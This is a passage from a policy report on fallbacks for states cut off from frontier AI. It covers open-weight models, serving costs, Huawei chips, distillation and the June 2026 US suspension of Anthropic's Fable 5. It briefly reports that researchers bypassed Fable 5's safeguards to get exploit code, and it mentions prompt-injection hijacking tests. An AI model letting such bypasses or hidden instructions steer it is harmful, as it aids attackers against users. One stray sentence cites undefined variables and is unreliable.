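| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Physics problems (CritPt) | 23% | 25% | 32% |

The first row uses Elo ratings. Under the usual formula, a judge comparing two pieces of work would prefer Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3 about 87 percent of the time, but to K3.1 Pro only about 53 percent. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 much less in physics and exam questions. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro led Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in analysing financial documents, but scored only 38 percent on scientific computing, where Opus 5.5 scored 63 percent and GPT-6 Astra 68 percent. A finance ministry might therefore lose very little by switching to K3.1 Pro, while a national laboratory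 could lose a lot.

Cloutier and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1, can do many of the coding and other tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. A recipient that had organized its office work around such tools would lose them along with the model.

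The cyber results are less favourable to open models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to attack the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running the attacker's own code. The best American models achieved it in about 20. K3.1 Pro did much better than K3 on Artificial Analysis's cyber tests in October, scoring 64 percent on the Cyber Index, ahead of DeepSeek's cheaper V4.1 Flash at 57.

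An open model that trails the frontier can still do serious damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A state cut off from closed models loses that head start, and its defenders must work with the same open models as its attackers, or worse ones.

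### What it takes to run Kimi K3

According to the Kimi launch announcement, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that takes 4 bits each. Northflank, a cloud company, worked out the minimum size before the release:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

Hyperstack, another cloud company, measured the actual download at 1,561 gigabytes. Some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter, which makes the download larger. K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so the chips must hold all the model's parameters.

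Dividing 1,561 by the memory of one chip gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the model. Real installations need more because the chips also store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these take up a lot of space when the conversation includes long documents.

| NVIDIA chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that hold the weights | Chips in a working installation | Total memory |
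|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | 2,304 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 | 2,560 GB |

The B300 figure comes from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the release notes for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The notes recommend eight B300s as the easiest choice. The H200 figure comes from a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, although NVIDIA has a set-up with 32 H200s. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of the older H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

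These installations run a single copy of the model. For production, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which cost over 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese article on the server-room costs of a "free" model. Almost any state could afford that, but serving a whole government would cost far more. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index at $2.11, at Moonshot's prices. If 100,000 officials each gave the model ten such tasks per working day, the bill would be about $530 million a year. Many everyday tasks are smaller, and a state running its own machines would not pay Moonshot's profit margin, but it would have to own or rent far more than 64 chips.

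For small users, paying Moonshot is cheaper than renting chips to run K3. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of K3's output, so Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour for 32 chips would buy about 4.3 million tokens. Ignoring charges for input, renting the chips saves money only if they produce more than about 1,200 tokens per second around the clock. But a recipient that wants a fallback nobody can withdraw has to pay for its own machines, which may sit partly idle.

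Running a downloaded model also requires people with the skills to make it work. The user with 16 H200s found that vLLM failed on those chips because of a memory bug, and had to switch to a different program. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and published its assessment about three weeks after the model's release. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its installation, and found that leaving out Z.ai's recommended instructions lowered mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. A capable government team can clearly do this work, but a ministry without one might get noticeably worse performance than the benchmarks suggest.

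Running the model domestically keeps sensitive data in the country but leaves the state responsible for security. One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the AI reads. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but it withstood fewer rounds of specially developed attacks than the American closed models. The licence is a smaller obstacle. Lambda, a cloud company, describes K3's licence as permissive, with a clause about selling the model as a service that should hardly affect a government's internal use.

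### A permanent copy that ages

A downloaded model keeps working, but it can quickly fall behind the frontier. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Revisions to the index could explain some of that change, since Raschka notes that its tests differ between versions.

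Suppose a recipient stores K3.1 Pro and the provider revokes access in December 2028. If nobody has published a better open-weight model by then, the stored model's lag behind the frontier will have grown from three months to about 27. If open developers keep up their recent pace, the recipient can download a newer model and be perhaps three to eight months behind. Its fallback therefore depends on companies that have no obligation to it, most of them Chinese. They might stop publishing their best models for commercial reasons or because of export controls such as those China has drafted.

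The recipient could train its copy further. Moonshot did this with K3 and raised its score on a test of long programming tasks from 13 to 67 percent in about three months. But Moonshot had built the model and had the staff and compute to improve it. A recipient that assembled the same resources while still part of the bargain would look very much like a state preparing for breakout. Updates that take fewer resources, such as connecting the model to a search engine or a library of new documents, keep its information current without making it much more capable.

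### Why users stay with closed models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many models through one interface. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens, although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Users often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving this demand to the better open models would have saved users about $25 billion in 2025. They suggest switching costs, brand loyalty and lack of information as possible reasons users did not switch.

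Revocation forces every user to switch, so loyalty and ignorance no longer keep anyone on closed models. The provider's only remaining leverage is the effort and expense of switching and any real difference in quality. Developers on OpenRouter can change models with little technical effort, so the difficulty of switching is a less convincing explanation for why they stay with closed models. They may know something about quality that benchmarks miss, as Cloutier and colleagues' preference for Fable suggests. Current market shares are therefore a poor guide to how much a state would lose after a few months of adjustment.

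The market has also changed since 2025. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. These figures compare two companies several months apart and don't measure market share, but they show that many businesses now find open models good enough to use on a large scale.

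The newsletter Interconnects describes a market where open models take over a task cheaply once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* forecasts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation. Much government work is repetitive, such as sorting applications, translating letters and answering routine questions. Open models are therefore a better fallback for a recipient that uses AI mostly for such work than for one that wants it for research.

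### Catching up by distillation

Developers of open-weight models follow the frontier by reading published research, working out how rivals' products behave, and sometimes using distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. The developer needs only enough access to the stronger model to collect its answers, not the model's weights.

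In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak cyber results lend the accusation some support. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers in that field for a developer to copy. But Moonshot might have trained K3 less on such tasks, so the results cannot show how much K3 relied on distillation.

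A fallback that depends on distillation partly depends on the provider. Revoking one recipient's access would not stop Moonshot from collecting answers, but closing access to all foreign users might, at least if the provider could also block resellers and false accounts. Suppose, using an invented figure, that open developers without distillation advanced at two thirds of the frontier's speed. They would fall four months further behind each year, so a four-month lag would become twelve months after two years. Their true speed could be much closer to the frontier's. Cloutier and colleagues expect other laboratories to work out the frontier's methods eventually even without distillation, though more slowly.

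A recipient state can also use distillation. While it still has access, it can collect the frontier model's answers to its own tax questions, medical notes and legal texts, in its own language, and use them to train a smaller open model for those jobs. This would improve its fallback for the tasks where it would most miss the provider's service, though it would not give the state a frontier model. The provider can forbid distillation in its terms and look for suspicious patterns of use, but a ministry that sends millions of ordinary requests a day already has much of the training material in its own records.

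## Can a rival great power replace what has been withdrawn?

An open-weight model comes without the chips to run it, and its developer has no obligation to release a newer one. Another great power could supply chips and newer models, host models on its own servers, pay for data centres and train engineers. That power is China for a state that the United States has cut off, and the United States for a state that China has cut off. The United States has much more to offer but usually charges more.

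### What China can offer

Hosted models would be the quickest replacement. A Chinese company can open an account for a foreign ministry without shipping hardware, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. But the ministry's data would go to servers under Chinese control, which many governments would accept only for some tasks. Chan and Tang (2026), in *As the US and China form AI blocs*, quote Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto who expects Japan to use cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications" despite its alliance with Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says regulators and insurers may refuse Chinese control systems in hospitals and power grids at any price.

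China also gives and lends money. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in Virginia, has counted at least 77 low- and middle-income countries with official Chinese grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI. Chan and Tang list Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya among the top recipients. The count doesn't measure how much money is involved, and a project that "enables" AI could be fairly ordinary digital infrastructure. Still, a government that already has a Chinese loan also has contracts and contacts that would shorten its wait for a replacement.

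Chinese AI chips are scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Epoch AI estimates that their combined processing power will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, because American export controls keep the best South Korean and American products out of China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

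Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make. Its older Ascend 910C had sold out in China by August 2026 (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei had been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt but has put its worldwide rollout on hold (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It still supplies a few foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026, in Russian).

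Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, probably holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then inferred the mix of chips from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. At that size, Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China and has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 H100-equivalents or as high as 141,000, which is about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

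The shortage would matter less to a small state than these totals suggest. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, and Horinger's capacity on paper equals about 2,500 such installations. One percent of Huawei's 2026 output is 15,000 chips. If Beijing wanted to rescue one small recipient for political reasons, it could find the chips by making a Chinese company wait. Rescuing several large recipients at once would be much harder, because Chinese companies would notice the loss.

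### Running models on Huawei chips

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's at running a trained model than at training one. To generate an answer, the chips must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed can matter more than processing power. The table compares two installations with enough memory for Kimi K3, based on Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

| | 16 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | 8 Nvidia B300s |
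|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 2,304 GB | 2,304 GB |
| Memory speed | 64 TB per second | 64 TB per second |
| Processing power, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second | 32 | 108 |
| Approximate price of the chips | $320,000 | $320,000 |

The Huawei installation has less than a third of the processing power but otherwise matches Nvidia's. It would probably do worse in practice, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more out of its chips. One version of the 950DT also has only 96 GB of memory, and the recipient would need 24 of those chips. The price is uncertain too, because the $20,000 per 950DT that Epoch AI assumes may not include the 60 percent increase that The Straits Times reported in September.

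DeepSeek already runs models for paying customers on Huawei's Ascend chips. In December 2026 it said that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has also released tools to help other developers use Ascend chips. A recipient could use that work, but engineers who have only used Nvidia's software would still find it difficult to switch. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. A Chinese replacement would therefore have to include training and technical support as well as hardware, and Huawei's best engineers are presumably busy with work in China.

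China's offer also depends on American chips. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware, though they use more domestic chips to run them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that an attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. The United States can therefore affect how good a fallback China offers by changing its chip policy towards China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The article also warns that China could then build AI data centres around the world that compete with American ones.

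### When China withdraws the benefits

A state that lost Chinese AI could usually find an American product at least as good. The United States has the best closed models, and Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The main difficulty is price, because a poor country that chose Chinese models because they were cheap might need help to afford the replacement.

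American open-weight models can solve part of this problem. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer chose Google's Gemma, which costs about the same to train, needs less compute to run and fits on a phone. Nobody had cut the developer off, but the example shows that a small project can switch between the two countries' models. Chinese models are still the more popular starting point. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts over 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 derived from Google's models.

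Machines are harder to replace than language models. Brookings describes China as already formidable in robotics and industrial automation, where American suppliers are less dominant. Chinese buyers installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A recipient that had automated its ports and factories with Chinese equipment would probably look to Japan or Germany for replacements before turning to the United States.

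### Two blocs and the states that deal with both

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, including minerals, chips, data centres and models. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, among them Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. At the launch conference, President Xi Jinping promised to support open-source models and provide AI as an "international public good", as Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*.

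These groups deal with supply and standards, not with restraint in developing frontier AI. They are still useful evidence about fallbacks because they show how easily a state can keep ties with both powers before either has cut it off.

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister visited Washington in June to join Pax Silica and flew to Shanghai three weeks later for WAICO's signing ceremony. Kazakhstan has minerals that the AI industry needs and cheap electricity for data centres. Chan and Tang report that it signed an investment deal earlier in 2026, worth up to $10 billion and involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Local officials say it received a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025. China also promised closer cooperation under the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Not all of the Chinese investment is in AI, and it came before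 WAICO existed, so these sums are not simply rewards for joining, but they show that Kazakhstan could attract money from both countries without choosing between them.

Indonesia has gained less so far, mainly the chance to keep its options open. It has nickel and copper and has joined WAICO, which gives it a place in China's efforts to shape international rules. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, says Indonesia should be able to take part in both groups and "choose the best system".

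Saudi Arabia has combined Chinese and American products. In September its AI company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing capacity with advanced chips. If Humain holds its own copy of the model, it could keep using it after a dispute with Beijing but would lose access to later versions. The Chinese model also gives Humain a fallback if a dispute with Washington cuts off American ones. Humain would keep the chips already in its data centres in that case, but it would struggle to get more. It still depends on the United States for growth because China is short of chips.

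Washington has objected to states that take part in both groups, and experts told Chan and Tang that states may not be able to choose freely for much longer. If states have to choose, a recipient that joins the provider's bloc could find it harder to turn to the other bloc later, and would then wait longer for a fallback.

### A rescuer with interests of its own

China can cut off supplies too. According to SemiAnalysis, it stopped supplying the United States with rare earth minerals and magnets in response to American chip restrictions. A small state would have less to retaliate with, and even if it ran a downloaded Chinese model, it would eventually need replacement chips.

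China presents its offer as open to everyone, so its conditions are harder to identify in advance than Washington's. It may also impose them later, when a country that has just lost American AI would find it hard to refuse a request for a mining concession or a vote at the United Nations.

China might also want to stop the recipient from building frontier AI, but the evidence is mixed. Xu said in September that Chinese companies may be unable to see the dangers that American laboratories describe, and may need to "speed up their pace" until they can. *Speed up their pace* (Stan 2026) reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. If Chinese leaders share Xu's view, they have little safety reason to punish breakout today. But Xu sells chips, which gives him a commercial interest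 in faster development, and he also called for balancing development with risk management. Chinese leaders might become more cautious as Chinese models improve.

The great powers could also oppose breakout even if they weren't worried about safety. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Chan and Tang that perhaps only the United States and China can build the largest and most powerful models. A third country with such models would weaken both countries' positions. China might therefore supply ordinary AI services to a state that the United States had cut off, but only if that state gave up its frontier project. The state would then have a new provider but still be unable to pursue the project for which it broke its agreement with the United States.

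On the other hand, China has worked hard to be seen as the generous AI power. Its embassy in Washington told Chan and Tang that AI "should not be owned by major countries". Joining an American punishment would therefore embarrass it, particularly if the target belonged to WAICO. Beijing's decision would probably depend on the recipient, because a friendly government with a modest research programme is easier to protect than a neighbour that looks capable of reaching the frontier.

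### China's rejection of Nvidia's H20

China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 shows how even a worse alternative can reduce the value of an offer. Nvidia had designed a weaker AI chip, the H20, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government then required a licence for the H20 too, but later reversed the decision. The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for permission to sell the chip and got it on condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 percent of the revenue.

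By September, Beijing no longer wanted Chinese companies to rely on Nvidia. It banned certain Nvidia chips the day before Huawei announced plans for faster chips of its own, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). The technology company Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to support domestic hardware. When President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much better H200, Beijing was still encouraging companies to buy Chinese, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia has since shipped small batches of H200s, which account for less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews. Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Xu now says Huawei sells more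 there than Nvidia.

The simplest explanation is that Huawei's chips had become good enough. They only had to match the H20, the restricted chip that Washington allowed China to buy, rather than Nvidia's best chips. In the compliance condition, b was already low and f was rising.

But if Chinese companies had preferred Huawei, Beijing would not have needed a ban. Leading laboratories still train on Nvidia chips, smugglers still bring them in, and Liang found in August 2026 that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200. This suggests that the H20 was still valuable to the companies and that the government chose to make them do without it.

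Xu's explanation is reliability. He concedes that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed, and that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide which products they can have. Washington had just demonstrated the danger by restricting the H20 and then allowing it again. But unreliability alone doesn't quite justify refusing the chips, because China could have bought H20s while they were available and used Huawei's after the next ban. Refusing makes more sense if Huawei needed customers to improve its chips and software, so that every H20 sold would have delayed the alternative. Beijing would then have been giving up present benefits to build a better fallback, much as Emerson's theory predicts for the weaker party in an unequal relation.

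Beijing may also have been bargaining. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China's rare earth exports moving again. If so, Beijing valued the H20 as a concession, whatever it thought of the chip. It may then have rejected the H20 to get a better offer, and the United States did later offer the H200, a better chip. But Nvidia's sales still did not return, which counts against the idea that Beijing was only holding out for a better chip.

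China's distrust of American supply and its industrial policy together seem to explain the episode best. Other recipients could share that distrust but could not respond in the same way, because they have no company like Huawei to protect. The closest they could come is to accept the provider's AI and pay for a fallback they hope not to use.

### Bargaining power or dependence

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argues that competition between the blocs gives power to "swing countries". Beijing has to court other countries because it is building a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. Kazakhstan's and Saudi Arabia's results support this. Both countries have something to offer each power and have not committed to either.

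Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are more pessimistic. They are writing about countries such as Britain and Germany, which have large economies and armed forces but no powerful frontier models of their own. They write that these countries' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing", and that they may need to align with the United States to get data centres and chips.

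These views conflict less than they appear to, because a country can have bargaining power when it joins a bloc and still be unable to replace what it receives. Kazakhstan could use Chinese interest to win a better data-centre deal from American companies. Once ministries and businesses relied on that data centre, Kazakhstan would have more to lose from an American cut-off, and Huawei might not have enough chips to replace the data centre. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang that the country is benefiting from both sides but is in a "very precarious spot". Competition between the two powers weakens either one's threat to withdraw only if the other would still be willing and able to step in.

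Leicht and Winter-Levy may also underestimate the richer middle powers. Brookings points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea make the lithography machines, materials and high-bandwidth memory on which American AI depends, so Washington would put its own industry at risk by cutting them off. Brookings advises them to stockpile chips, make their software easy to move between suppliers, and keep open-weight models in reserve, rather than use this dependence as a threat. These measures would not make them independent. Noetra, a Japanese project which Brookings cites as a promising start, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

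## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and lifted the ban on 30 June. No state had broken an agreement, and the US government demanded nothing from the states that lost access. The episode is still the best evidence so far of how quickly a government can withdraw a frontier model and what users do without it.

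### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, blocks most requests that could help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it announced the same day that it was withdrawing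 both models from all customers, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, stayed available.

Lutnick said military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not withdraw. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order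 denied foreign hackers very little that a Chinese company wasn't already supplying.

The order's legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore act alone, and the models went offline within hours.

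Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic began restoring it to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models. Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised to give the government more early access to future models for testing.

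### What governments said and sought

The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*). She also said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*), which seems more like a request to regain access than a decision to do without it.

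President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). But at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he discussed with other leaders and technology executives how to deploy the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The same week, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at a Paris technology fair (Davies, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026).

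Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". The harshest comments came from Dutch party politicians, not the Dutch government. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would "face digital colonization". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Geert Wilders and party leaders in France also called for sovereignty.

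These are declarations of intent, and speeches about sovereignty are easy to make. Macron's diplomacy is slightly better evidence, because a leader who thought the available substitutes were just as good would have had less reason to spend a summit trying to get American models back. According to The Decoder, European researchers were also divided. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access by contract.

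The closest thing to action was France's decision to replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the Anthropic affair. But Palantir's product isn't a frontier model, and governments rarely choose a replacement for such a system in a few days, so the affair probably sped up or justified an existing plan.

Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). This would have replaced one American company with another, and a second supplier is a poor fallback when the same government can cut off both. By the end of the month, Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

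### What users switched to

The most careful study of the suspension, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the three days before the order. Claude Code can record which model helped with a proposed change to a program. While Fable 5 was available, it was recorded on 82 percent of these developers' proposed changes. During the suspension, it was recorded on under 1 percent, and Opus 4.8 was recorded on 75 percent.

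The suspension barely affected the work of developers who had used Fable 5. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, to account for changes that affected all developers at the time. The share of proposals added to a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The Fable 5 users also made about as many proposals as before, 5.0 a day during the suspension and 4.8 before the launch.

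Hua's measure could easily miss a loss of quality. More than 90 percent of proposals already succeeded before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had approved 95 percent of the accepted changes themselves. The study covers only public projects. It also identifies the model only when a developer used Claude Code, so if a programmer switched to OpenAI or an open-weight model for part of the work, the data would not show the new model.

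Traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, can show when developers switch suppliers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on the personal site yage.ai, collected the weekly figures. Anthropic's volume in the table is its share multiplied by the total volume.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume, trillions of tokens | Z.ai's share |
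|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (launch and withdrawal) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, took most of what Anthropic lost. The figures don't support this very well. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and a strong, cheap new model would have won users that week anyway. The zeros also seem to leave out Z.ai's previous model, which already handled about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2 percent of the traffic. Anthropic's volume fell by only about 5 percent from its peak and stayed roughly a fifth above its level before the launch. Chinese models were also popular on OpenRouter before the order. Gordon reports that they held the top four places in the week Anthropic withdrew Fable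 5.

The company Vercel passes requests from business software to AI models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of Vercel's tokens in June, up from 11 percent in April. Daily use of GLM-5.2 grew about fiftyfold between its release and the end of June, although any new model starts from almost nothing. Most of the open-weight volume came from DeepSeek, whose growth had begun earlier. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, about the same as in April. Vercel doesn't attribute any of these changes to the suspension.

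Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, said that American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the order. But the firms may never use these contracts, and the rise in share price reflects only what investors expected.

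No good public data show how many foreign governments or companies moved their work to an open-weight or non-American model because of the order. A breakdown of traffic by country would not be enough to work this out, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. A larger shift abroad than in the United States would show how much more foreigners worried about another cut-off, but not how much losing the model had affected them.

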